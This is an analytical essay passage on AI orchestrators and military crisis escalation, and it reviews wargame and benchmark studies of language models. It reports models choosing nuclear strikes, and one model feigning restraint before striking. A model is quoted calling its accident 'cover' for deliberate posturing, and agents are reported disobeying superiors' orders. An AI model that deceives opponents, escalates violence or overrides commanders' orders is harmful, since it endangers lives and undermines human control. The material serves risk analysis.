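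Physical machines also react slowly and cannot undo their actions. A coding agent that makes a bad change can restore the previous version in a second, but a boat heading for the wrong harbour may need an hour to turn round and get clear, and by then people on shore have seen it. None of the six tasks in Kim and colleagues' study involved physical machines, which they list as a limitation. The kitchen robots existed only in a simulator, which let them slice an egg they had already smashed.

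The measured success rates and the ranking of team structures therefore cannot be carried over to a military operation. Like the trials with military staffs, these experiments did not measure how an opponent would react.

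## How orchestrated systems could change the course of a crisis

The harm from a coordination failure in the strait depends largely on how the other side responds. Nuclear strategists have studied this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, considered two sides that each see a small chance of a surprise attack by the other. Each knows that the other is also afraid and might strike first out of fear, which gives each a further reason to strike first. The small initial chance grows as these fears compound, and Schelling asked whether this could happen even between two rational players.

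In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels it must strike first, even in a crisis, so war breaks out only if somebody deliberately chooses it. An orchestrator could weaken this stability in at least six ways, but it could also strengthen it. The arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical. Horowitz thinks the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers have hardly tested claims that AI is destabilising.

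### Less time to decide

An orchestrator shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, so the opponent has to hurry too. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may doubt that they would have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects that fear to make two risky policies more attractive: launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, and pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch. Haste also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberation.

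Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, also argues that during AI-enabled operations in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders may feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation. The commander in the strait has already done something similar on a smaller scale by letting the orchestrator jam radars without asking for approval.

Competition makes such permissions more likely. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare (quoted in Altmann and Sauer, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2017). Jamming is electronic warfare, so even this cautious policy would cover what the orchestrator does in the strait. Work also conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival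 were more willing to delegate.

### Routine tasks that look like an attack

The jammed radar and the two boats near the harbour looked like a raid, although each task was routine. The political scientist Barry Posen described a more dangerous version of this problem in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He argued that ordinary conventional operations can unintentionally threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, for example by destroying radars that the opponent also needs to detect a nuclear attack. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites Posen for the broader point that attacking certain targets may cross a higher threshold and provoke a stronger response.

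The commander's order to track every naval vessel could have this effect even if nobody fires a shot. If one of the vessels is a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, the orchestrator will, as designed, combine a drone's sighting, a sonar contact and a departure time from the harbour. Horowitz warns that tracking such submarines can look tactically attractive while undermining the other state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He also doubts that drones and sensors can make the sea transparent, since underwater vehicles have little power, communicate poorly and would need an enormous number of sensors to help them. But he adds that states act more on perception than on reality. A government that finds drones above its submarine three days in a row may act before it knows whether they can keep tracking it.

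### Missed signals of restraint

Commanders who want to avoid a fight often show it through small acts, such as turning away, switching off a targeting radar or letting a warning shot go unanswered. An orchestrator may miss such a signal because its plan has no way to represent it. If a patrol boat stops a mile short of a boundary, the software may record only a slower target and send a spare drone elsewhere.

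An orchestrator may also send signals that nobody intended. For example, it might recall three drones because their batteries are low, and the other side could take this as a concession. When the recharged drones return an hour later, the other side could see that as a broken promise.

In a wargame for a 2020 study, RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The players invented a new signal, switching their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Outside a game, an opponent might not notice this signal, because a drone looks the same after it is given more autonomy.

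### Doubt about who gave the order

A government whose forces come under attack has to judge whether the other government intended the attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. According to Lin-Greenberg, this nearly triggered US strikes on air defence sites on the island. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), a study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that military command traditionally assumes human intent at every level, with authority passing down from one level to the next. AI can make that chain less clear. Even the state that launched an orchestrated operation may need days to find out whether a minister, the commander or the software chose an action.

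The same doubt can calm a crisis if both governments prefer to call the incident a software fault and drop the matter. That works only while the explanation is believable. If a state passes off one deliberate attack as a malfunction, its opponent will be less inclined to accept that explanation after a real malfunction.

### Fewer lives at stake

Uncrewed systems keep soldiers out of danger, so a navy might send a drone where it would never send a crew. Altmann and Sauer argue that this also makes it politically easier to use force, especially in democracies, and that cheap swarms that are hard to defend against would give an advantage to the side that attacks first.

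Lin-Greenberg found that having fewer lives at stake can also limit retaliation. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To isolate the effect of the crew, he had 28 people with military experience play out an invented crisis in seven teams. Four teams learned that a missile had brought down an American drone, and three that it had brought down a crewed aircraft and killed all four people on board. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike in return, while all three of the other teams did.

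The experiment had only seven teams, and the players faced a script instead of a live opponent, but surveys of military officers supported the result. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated drone losses could provoke a stronger response. The experiment also covered only the loss of drones, not deaths caused by drones, which are possible in the strait because the patrol boats there have crews.

The net effect therefore depends on how many more incidents drones cause. If, for example, the loss of a crewed aircraft had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war and the loss of a drone a 2 per cent chance, a navy that lost ten drones instead of one aircraft would face a risk of war of about 18 per cent rather than 10, assuming the incidents were independent. An orchestrator makes it easy to keep many drones close to an opponent at once, so the number of incidents could well rise.

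### Two systems reacting to each other

If both sides use agents, neither side's tests of its own software can show how the two will behave together. A 2025 SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states deploy AI agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get through defences more easily, while the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Both agents perform their tasks well, but without proper human oversight and rules for managing escalation, they could drive each other into attacks with real-world consequences.

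This case is hypothetical, but the gap in testing behind it is real. The essay says that most safety evaluations happen within individual laboratories, and that no framework requires or enables companies to test how their agents behave together. It proposes neutral test environments where models from different providers can interact. Two hostile navies are unlikely to share their orchestrators for such tests. Altmann and Sauer think that nobody could test or train for such encounters, or foresee every possible outcome.

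### A simple reaction model

A simple calculation shows when an exchange between two sides grows. Each side answers what it observed with r times as much, so after n responses the level of hostile activity is

Lₙ = L₀ × rⁿ

where L₀ is the level of the first act. If r is 0.8, the level falls below half after four responses and the exchange dies down. If r is exactly 1, it continues unchanged. If r is 1.2, the level doubles in about four responses and passes ten times its starting point in 13.

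| Time per response, with r = 1.2 | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six hours | 1 day | 3 days 6 hours |
| Ten minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Ten seconds | 40 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds |

The exchange grows by the same factor per response in every row, but faster responses leave less time for somebody to stop it. At six hours per response, a government can hold a meeting before each reply. At ten seconds, 60 responses have passed by the time a commander who needs ten minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and order a halt has done so. The formula then gives a level 56,000 times the original, which no navy could reach. In practice, the exchange would have ended earlier, when one side ran out of drones. When r is below 1, speed helps because the exchange dies down sooner. At an r of 0.8 and ten seconds per response, it loses more than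 half its strength in 40 seconds, before the commander has heard about it.

The two sides can have different values of r, and the exchange then grows if the product of the two values is above 1. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes two booksellers' pricing programs that escalated in this way. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to 1.270589 times the new price. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. The higher price peaked at $23.7 million, while used copies of the same book were listed on Amazon from $35.54.

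One of the booksellers' programs always charged slightly less than its rival, and prices soared anyway. Likewise, a navy that answers each act with 0.9 times as much will still escalate if its opponent answers with 1.2 times as much. The exchange would shrink only if the navy answered with less than 0.83 times as much. A slow exchange is safer only if people are watching it. The programs made only one round of changes a day, which left plenty of time to intervene, but prices kept rising until somebody noticed.

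A side can have an r above 1 without meaning to escalate. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers. The volunteers tried to match the force they had felt but typically pressed about 40 per cent harder, according to a description that Althouse (2006) quotes. At r = 1.4, the force doubles in about two responses. Shergill and colleagues conclude that each person honestly reports what they feel and the escalation is a by-product of how the brain processes force.

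A machine with a pressure gauge would avoid that error, but no instrument measures hostility, so an orchestrator would have to estimate it. An orchestrator that overestimates every hostile act by 20 per cent and replies in exact proportion to its estimate has an r of 1.2, even though nobody told it to be aggressive. This would also be a common-cause failure, because all the units the orchestrator directs would overreact, whereas in a human fleet only some captains would.

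### What the model leaves out

The model is a simplified relative of the arms race equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who began work on them around the First World War:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other, α and β measure how strongly the cost of arms restrains each, and g and h are standing grievances. The system is unstable when kl is greater than αβ, meaning the reactions outweigh the restraint. Grievances matter even in a stable system. If r is 0.8 in the simpler model but each response also adds 10 units of hostility for unrelated reasons, the level settles at 50 instead of falling to zero.

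Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sees the model's vagueness as both a strength and a weakness. The model can describe many kinds of rivalry, but nobody can test it without first deciding what its quantities stand for. The same is true of r, since a value of 1.2 has no clear meaning for an act like jamming a radar until someone decides how to measure that act.

The simpler model leaves out much more. It puts all hostile acts on one scale, although a single death may matter more than a hundred jammed radars. It keeps r constant, although leaders may become frightened or cautious as the danger grows. It omits talks, allies, limits on ammunition and travel time. Neither side can abandon gradual escalation and launch an all-out attack, the decision that worried Schelling. The model also treats speed and r as independent, but acting faster could raise r by leaving less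 time to check an ambiguous report.

### "Flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, uses the term "flash war" for fighting that escalates too fast for humans to control. The name comes from the 2010 "flash crash", in which interacting trading programs helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share if its price moves too quickly, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. Altmann and Sauer explain that rival states have no authority above them to enforce common rules, as traders on a stock exchange do.

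Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms waiting close to each other during a severe crisis, each of which must react within a split second or risk destruction. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. During the Cold War, people had time to double-check false alarms because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

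Persi Paoli and colleagues say flash wars are plausible and that AI agents make them more so. They also describe a slower route to the same result, in which software recommends more aggressive actions or people misread its advice. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also applies the flash crash comparison to decision-support systems. An orchestrator with no control over weapons could therefore still contribute to an escalating exchange, at a pace set by how quickly officers approve its plans.

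Physical limits slow most fighting. However fast the software is, a boat may need an hour to reach its target, which gives commanders time to act. Jamming, cyber-attacks and combat between drones that are already close together have no such delay. In the strait, a flash war would most likely begin with jamming, and it might escalate further if the jammed side expected an attack to follow.

### The case that automation steadies a crisis

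People who expect automation to help can argue from the same model that machines would have a lower r. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, summarise their opponents' argument that machines feel no fear or stress, don't overreact, and have no instinct for self-preservation, so they could wait before returning fire. A frightened crew under a low-flying drone may shoot because they could be killed within seconds, while an uncrewed boat can wait and risk only equipment. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people already make fatal mistakes.

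This argument is strong for a drone with simple rules but less certain for an orchestrator built on a language model. The model has no fear of its own, but it learned from a great deal of writing by frightened and angry people and may imitate them.

A designer can also set a fixed limit, which in the model limits escalation more than a low r does. If the orchestrator may never jam more than three transmitters, an opponent with an r of 1.2 will not go beyond the equivalent of 3.6, so the limit restrains both sides. But a real opponent who learns of the limit may go past 3.6 because it expects no further response.

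Horowitz gives good reasons to think that many armed forces would accept such limits. Militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and like to keep full control of them, and leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. He finds that many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume that states will ignore these interests. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But that agreement doesn't cover jammers or surveillance drones, and militaries' desire for control competes with their fear of a faster rival. Like Horowitz, Scharre thinks that armed forces don't necessarily want to remove humans from decisions, but he thinks competition pushes them to do it, according to Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with him.

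Automation may also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner, which Horowitz expects could reduce the pressure to strike first on a false alarm. He considers the fear of a sudden conventional defeat less alarming than it sounds, because nuclear war plans already allow for a war going badly and quickly. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because conventional attacks could then put nuclear forces at risk, much as Posen feared.

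Better information could reduce the fear of surprise attack. If each side can see that the other's ships are at anchor and its missile crews are at home, there is less fear for Schelling's multiplier to amplify. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal called "deterrence by detection", in which drones help prevent conflict by revealing an opponent's preparations early. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack can improve a country's own military position. For example, two navies that both watch the strait could agree not to interfere with each other's surveillance drones.

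Relying on better information has two problems. Surveillance that can show a harbour is empty can also find submarines, and an opponent will use AI to hide as well as to search. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes a RAND report that predicts "fog of war machines", which would orchestrate swarms of decoys to mislead the other side. An orchestrator that has encountered many decoys may start to discount even genuine signs of peace.

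### Which assumptions decide

The two cases disagree more about how states will set up these systems than about what the machines can do. The optimists assume that an orchestrator will respond to an ambiguous act less strongly than the act itself, or stop at a fixed limit. The pessimists assume that it will match the act in full and treat doubtful signs as hostile. The same software could behave either way, depending on its instructions.

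A second assumption concerns the time that automation saves, which makes a crisis safer only if the staff uses it to check rather than to move first. Each side's choice also depends on the other's, because it is hard to wait when the opponent has automated its response. Altmann and Sauer limit their warning about runaway exchanges to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons.

Much also depends on whether a state could still fight back if it held its fire and turned out to be wrong. Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for nuclear forces that can survive an attack, so that they need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Horowitz comes to a similar conclusion about AI, that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with automation. In the strait, a navy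 with reserves out of range can lose five drones and wait for an explanation, but a navy whose only missile boats are in the harbour that the other side's drones are circling has a reason to act at once.

Trust in the software also matters, and it can be too high or too low. Horowitz expects people to overestimate new systems at first and later distrust them even after they have improved. The early period is more dangerous because overconfidence increases automation bias. Armed forces appear to be in that period with orchestrators now, judging by the wargame team that kept following an impossible plan because the software had approved it.

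Of these assumptions, r should be the easiest to check before a crisis, at least for one's own side. Engineers can inspect a fixed limit in the code, but the r of an orchestrator built on a language model is not written in its code. Testers have to provoke the system many times and record how strongly it retaliates.

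## What language models do in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have placed language models in simulated crises and recorded how strongly they respond. In most of these games, a model plays the government of a state and chooses each action from a list that ranges from talks to nuclear war. Researchers can run hundreds of these games at low cost, which would not be possible with generals. The results vary greatly with the model, the rules and the wording, so interpreting them requires knowing how the game was designed.

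### The first games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game that much later work copies. In each game, copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, and another model described the consequences, which became the next day's starting point. Actions scored from −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60 points for nuclear escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later rebuilt the game. Five models (Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4) each played ten games from a neutral start, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyber-attack, for a total of 150 games.

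Escalation rose at first with every model, and none brought it down over the fortnight. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and violent or nuclear acts were rare outliers. One such act greatly raises the average escalation score, because it takes 30 peace initiatives to offset a single nuclear attack. Ten games per condition are also too few to measure rare events. If a model started a nuclear war in one game in a hundred, a set of ten games would include none about 90 per cent of the time.

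The model that described the consequences may have added to the escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, calls this escalation through adjudication. If the model acting as referee describes an ambiguous drone flight as harassment, the other players respond to it as harassment, whatever the player who sent the drone meant.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, with two moves and 21 possible actions, and models simulated the same teams. People and models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The written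 discussions contained little real exchange. The models also could not reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences, which is a serious weakness in software meant to predict how a particular opponent will react.

This is still the best human baseline in the field, because the human players were experts and played the same game as the models. But developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

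### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the other's choice.

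The list had 30 options, each with a value hidden from the models. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Once a player reached the nuclear options, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance each turn of replacing the player's choice with an option one to three steps higher. Only the affected player learned that this was an accident.

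| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The win columns leave out the three games in which a model played against itself.

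Payne writes that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure counts every game in which a player reached 450 or higher, but two of the options above 450 are threats to launch, so some of those games may have contained threats but no strike.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between conditions, with a typical peak of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. An accident turned these strikes into all-out war. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time frame may be dangerous under another.

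The deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and in two of the four the player faced annihilation or the overthrow of its government. But GPT-5.2 still peaked at between 450 and 950 in the two milder scenarios, so the threat to survival can't be the whole explanation. The most likely trigger is a last turn after which defeat is final. A commander sets that kind of deadline by telling an orchestrator to find a submarine by Friday and treating anything less as failure.

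The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained ground in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat of strategic nuclear attack counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made first use advantageous. The instructions for one scenario stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, such as a minor pullback. But under these rules a concession gave up ground and gained nothing in return, so a model trying to win had little reason to make one.

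The rules were the same for every model, so they cannot explain the differences between models. In a scenario about keeping allies, the game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the escalation ladder within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. One game per pairing is weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the argument that escalation depends on the combination of both sides' reactions. These games cannot be used to calculate a reaction ratio, because the numbers on the ladder are arbitrary.

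The accidents are the part of the games most like the strait scenario. They happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government facing such an opponent would have good reason to doubt its explanations even when they were true.

### Single questions on real states

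Benchmarks replace the game with many separate questions, which gives far more data but no opponent who responds to the model's choices. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, tested seven models on questions built from 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, for a total of 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. It scored escalation by which preset responses a model picked. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B escalated significantly more than the others. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia.

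Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a successor on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in August 2026. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

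Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often and ERNIE least often. Both models are Chinese, so the maker's country doesn't predict the result. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

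For an orchestrator, the instability of the answers matters more than the averages. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a dangerous act one time in five, five test runs would miss it about a third of the time, but an orchestrator making hundreds of decisions a day would soon produce that recommendation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

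To test whether models chose listed options only because they had no alternative, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element. But the main list had no option to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message, which is much of what governments do in a crisis. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would be more restrained or more consistent.

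### The same models, opposite results

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested three of the same models and got very different results. In this game, only one side has nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds of rising tension, the model advises that side in the final round by recommending an action on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). A launch wins immediately, and the other side cannot retaliate. The instructions state that the leadership expects to win and don't mention civilians. Nine models faced three versions of the final round in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination, for a total of 3,240 decisions.

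| Model | Nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions | Launches in Touchent's game when losing | When level | When winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Under 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Under 2% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 53% |

The launch rates are for instructions in English. Neither set of figures measures the models' true willingness to use nuclear weapons. The figures differ because the models in one study give advice on a realistic dilemma, while those in the other look for the winning move in a board game without consequences. Touchent chose the board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The design therefore depends on models treating the scenario as a game, which strengthens the objection that they may only be playing. This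 is also worrying for armed forces, because anyone who can describe a real operation as an exercise may be able to remove the same hesitation.

Small changes in language or instructions had large effects on models that hesitated to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English games it was already winning and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. With English instructions but analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Claude launched in 1 of the 13 games in which its English reasoning included unprompted moral words, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent notes that this is only a correlation, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

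Legal language in a model's instructions can also reduce escalation. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought the rate of escalation back close to its starting level.

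Country names also affect the models' choices, but the effect differs between benchmarks. In the foreign policy benchmark, the models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States and Britain. In the nuclear one, they chose nuclear options least often for the United States, at about 10 per cent, and most often for North Korea, at 31 per cent. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines and the models referred to them in their reasons.

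The newest and weakest evidence comes from *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test published on a personal website. Fitoussi asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about two states in a confrontation, then swapped their names. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not behave this way. A dozen runs of one scenario prove little, but they are a reason for a navy to test its software with the real names of its opponents as well as with "Red" and "Blue".

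Because so many details change the outcome, a high rate of escalation in one game doesn't show that the model caused it. League and Dawson (2026) drew that lesson in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* from their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they concluded that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another.

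### Games with human players

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the briefings and action lists that American universities had used with business students. The four exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Instructors had rated the severity of each action on a six-step scale. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of 63 decisions. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent of 45 decisions.

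Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices also became more severe, so the scenarios probably encouraged this. The models' explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A commander who read only the explanations might not notice that the actions were becoming more severe.

The human baseline is weak because the players were students and each choice came from a single group, when another group might well have chosen differently. A model's agreement with them therefore does not show good judgement.

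*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day. The institute gave the model a scoring system that penalised the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

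The model never threatened nuclear war and stayed below open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged film. Experts on Russia found the model too rational, which Wolfe attributes partly to the penalty. Participants noticed that the pressure sometimes seemed to rise regardless of what NATO did. A system that behaves this way might not overreact, but it would also fail to respond to restraint.

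This was one game with an old model, so it cannot show how often a model would behave this way. But it counts against the idea that language models always escalate quickly.

In the RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020), by contrast, people made the decisions and machines did much of the fighting, and machine speed led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, concludes more broadly that when forces combine people and machines, deterrence is no longer only about people influencing people. Planners also have to consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people and machines deterring each other.

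The forces in the RAND game were imaginary, and their behaviour was what experienced people expected. The finding about speed is therefore more an informed judgement than a measurement. The players' own decisions are better evidence because real people made them. Wong and colleagues recommended assessing new systems and new ways of using them for their potential to escalate, and running more games at higher levels of command. Most of the work since then has used models as the players instead.

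### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes would reduce escalation in Rivera's game. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case, and ran the neutral scenario ten times with each change. One change adjusted the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The others each added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions.

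| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write privately about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write privately about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent, evidently less than instructing it to think about de-escalation before it acted. With that instruction, nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per nation per game to none. This is encouraging but based on few events, since eight nations would take about six nuclear actions in ten games at the original rate.

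Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that a poor set-up explains part of the escalation in early studies. Even the calmest version escalated over the 14 days. The score also ignores whether a nation achieved its aims, so a government that gave up everything would look successful. This matters because in Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's rivals learned that it would hold back, and they beat it every time. A cautious instruction might also fail just when it is needed, as GPT-5.2's caution did when it faced a deadline.

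Evidence about training is more indirect. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes in its brief on Rivera's study that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. This suggests that ordinary safety training helps, but the comparison rests on one model, and none of these studies retrained a model to see whether it would escalate less. Better reasoning alone may not help. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents in simulations of catastrophic decisions and found that stronger reasoning abilities often increased the risk.

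### The missing test: an orchestrator with subordinates

In nearly all these games, one model plays a whole state. It receives one description of the world and makes one decision, which is then carried out without error. No summary omits information, no subordinate agent misreads a task, and no two routine orders combine into something that looks like a raid. The games are therefore evidence about the judgement of the model at the top, but not about the structure below it.

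They are also too coarse to distinguish the choices in the strait. On Payne's list of 30 options, everything the orchestrator there may do would fit into about two: deploying forces, and reconnaissance flights with border incursions. Jamming isn't on the list. The dangerous choices in the strait, such as whether to fly 300 metres or three kilometres from a patrol boat, all fall inside a single step of the ladder.

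Several studies have tested parts of the problem. Xu and colleagues found that agents can disobey instructions and a superior's commands, which bears on whether subordinates would respect a limit or an order to stop. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a language model assigns rules of engagement to several agents in a simulated chase, while separate software controls their movements and enforces safety limits. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) puts a model in command of several ground vehicles in a simulated fight. Both have the right structure, but their opponents are there to be caught or beaten, and neither includes an opposing government that has to interpret a manoeuvre. Solopova and colleagues mention a geopolitical test bed with fixed hierarchies of agents in an invented world. No published study appears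 to have tested an orchestrator and its subordinates in a simulated crisis and compared them with the alternatives.

Such an experiment would give the same mission, forces and information to a single agent, an orchestrated team, a swarm and a human staff. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) explains that anyone who simulates a leader with advisers must specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. For the strait, the designers would also have to decide what each subordinate sees, how long its reports may be and which orders need the commander's approval. Adding advisers would not necessarily make decisions more cautious. The same paper cites experiments in which neither discussion among equals nor consulting advisers significantly reduced people's bias towards hawkish choices.

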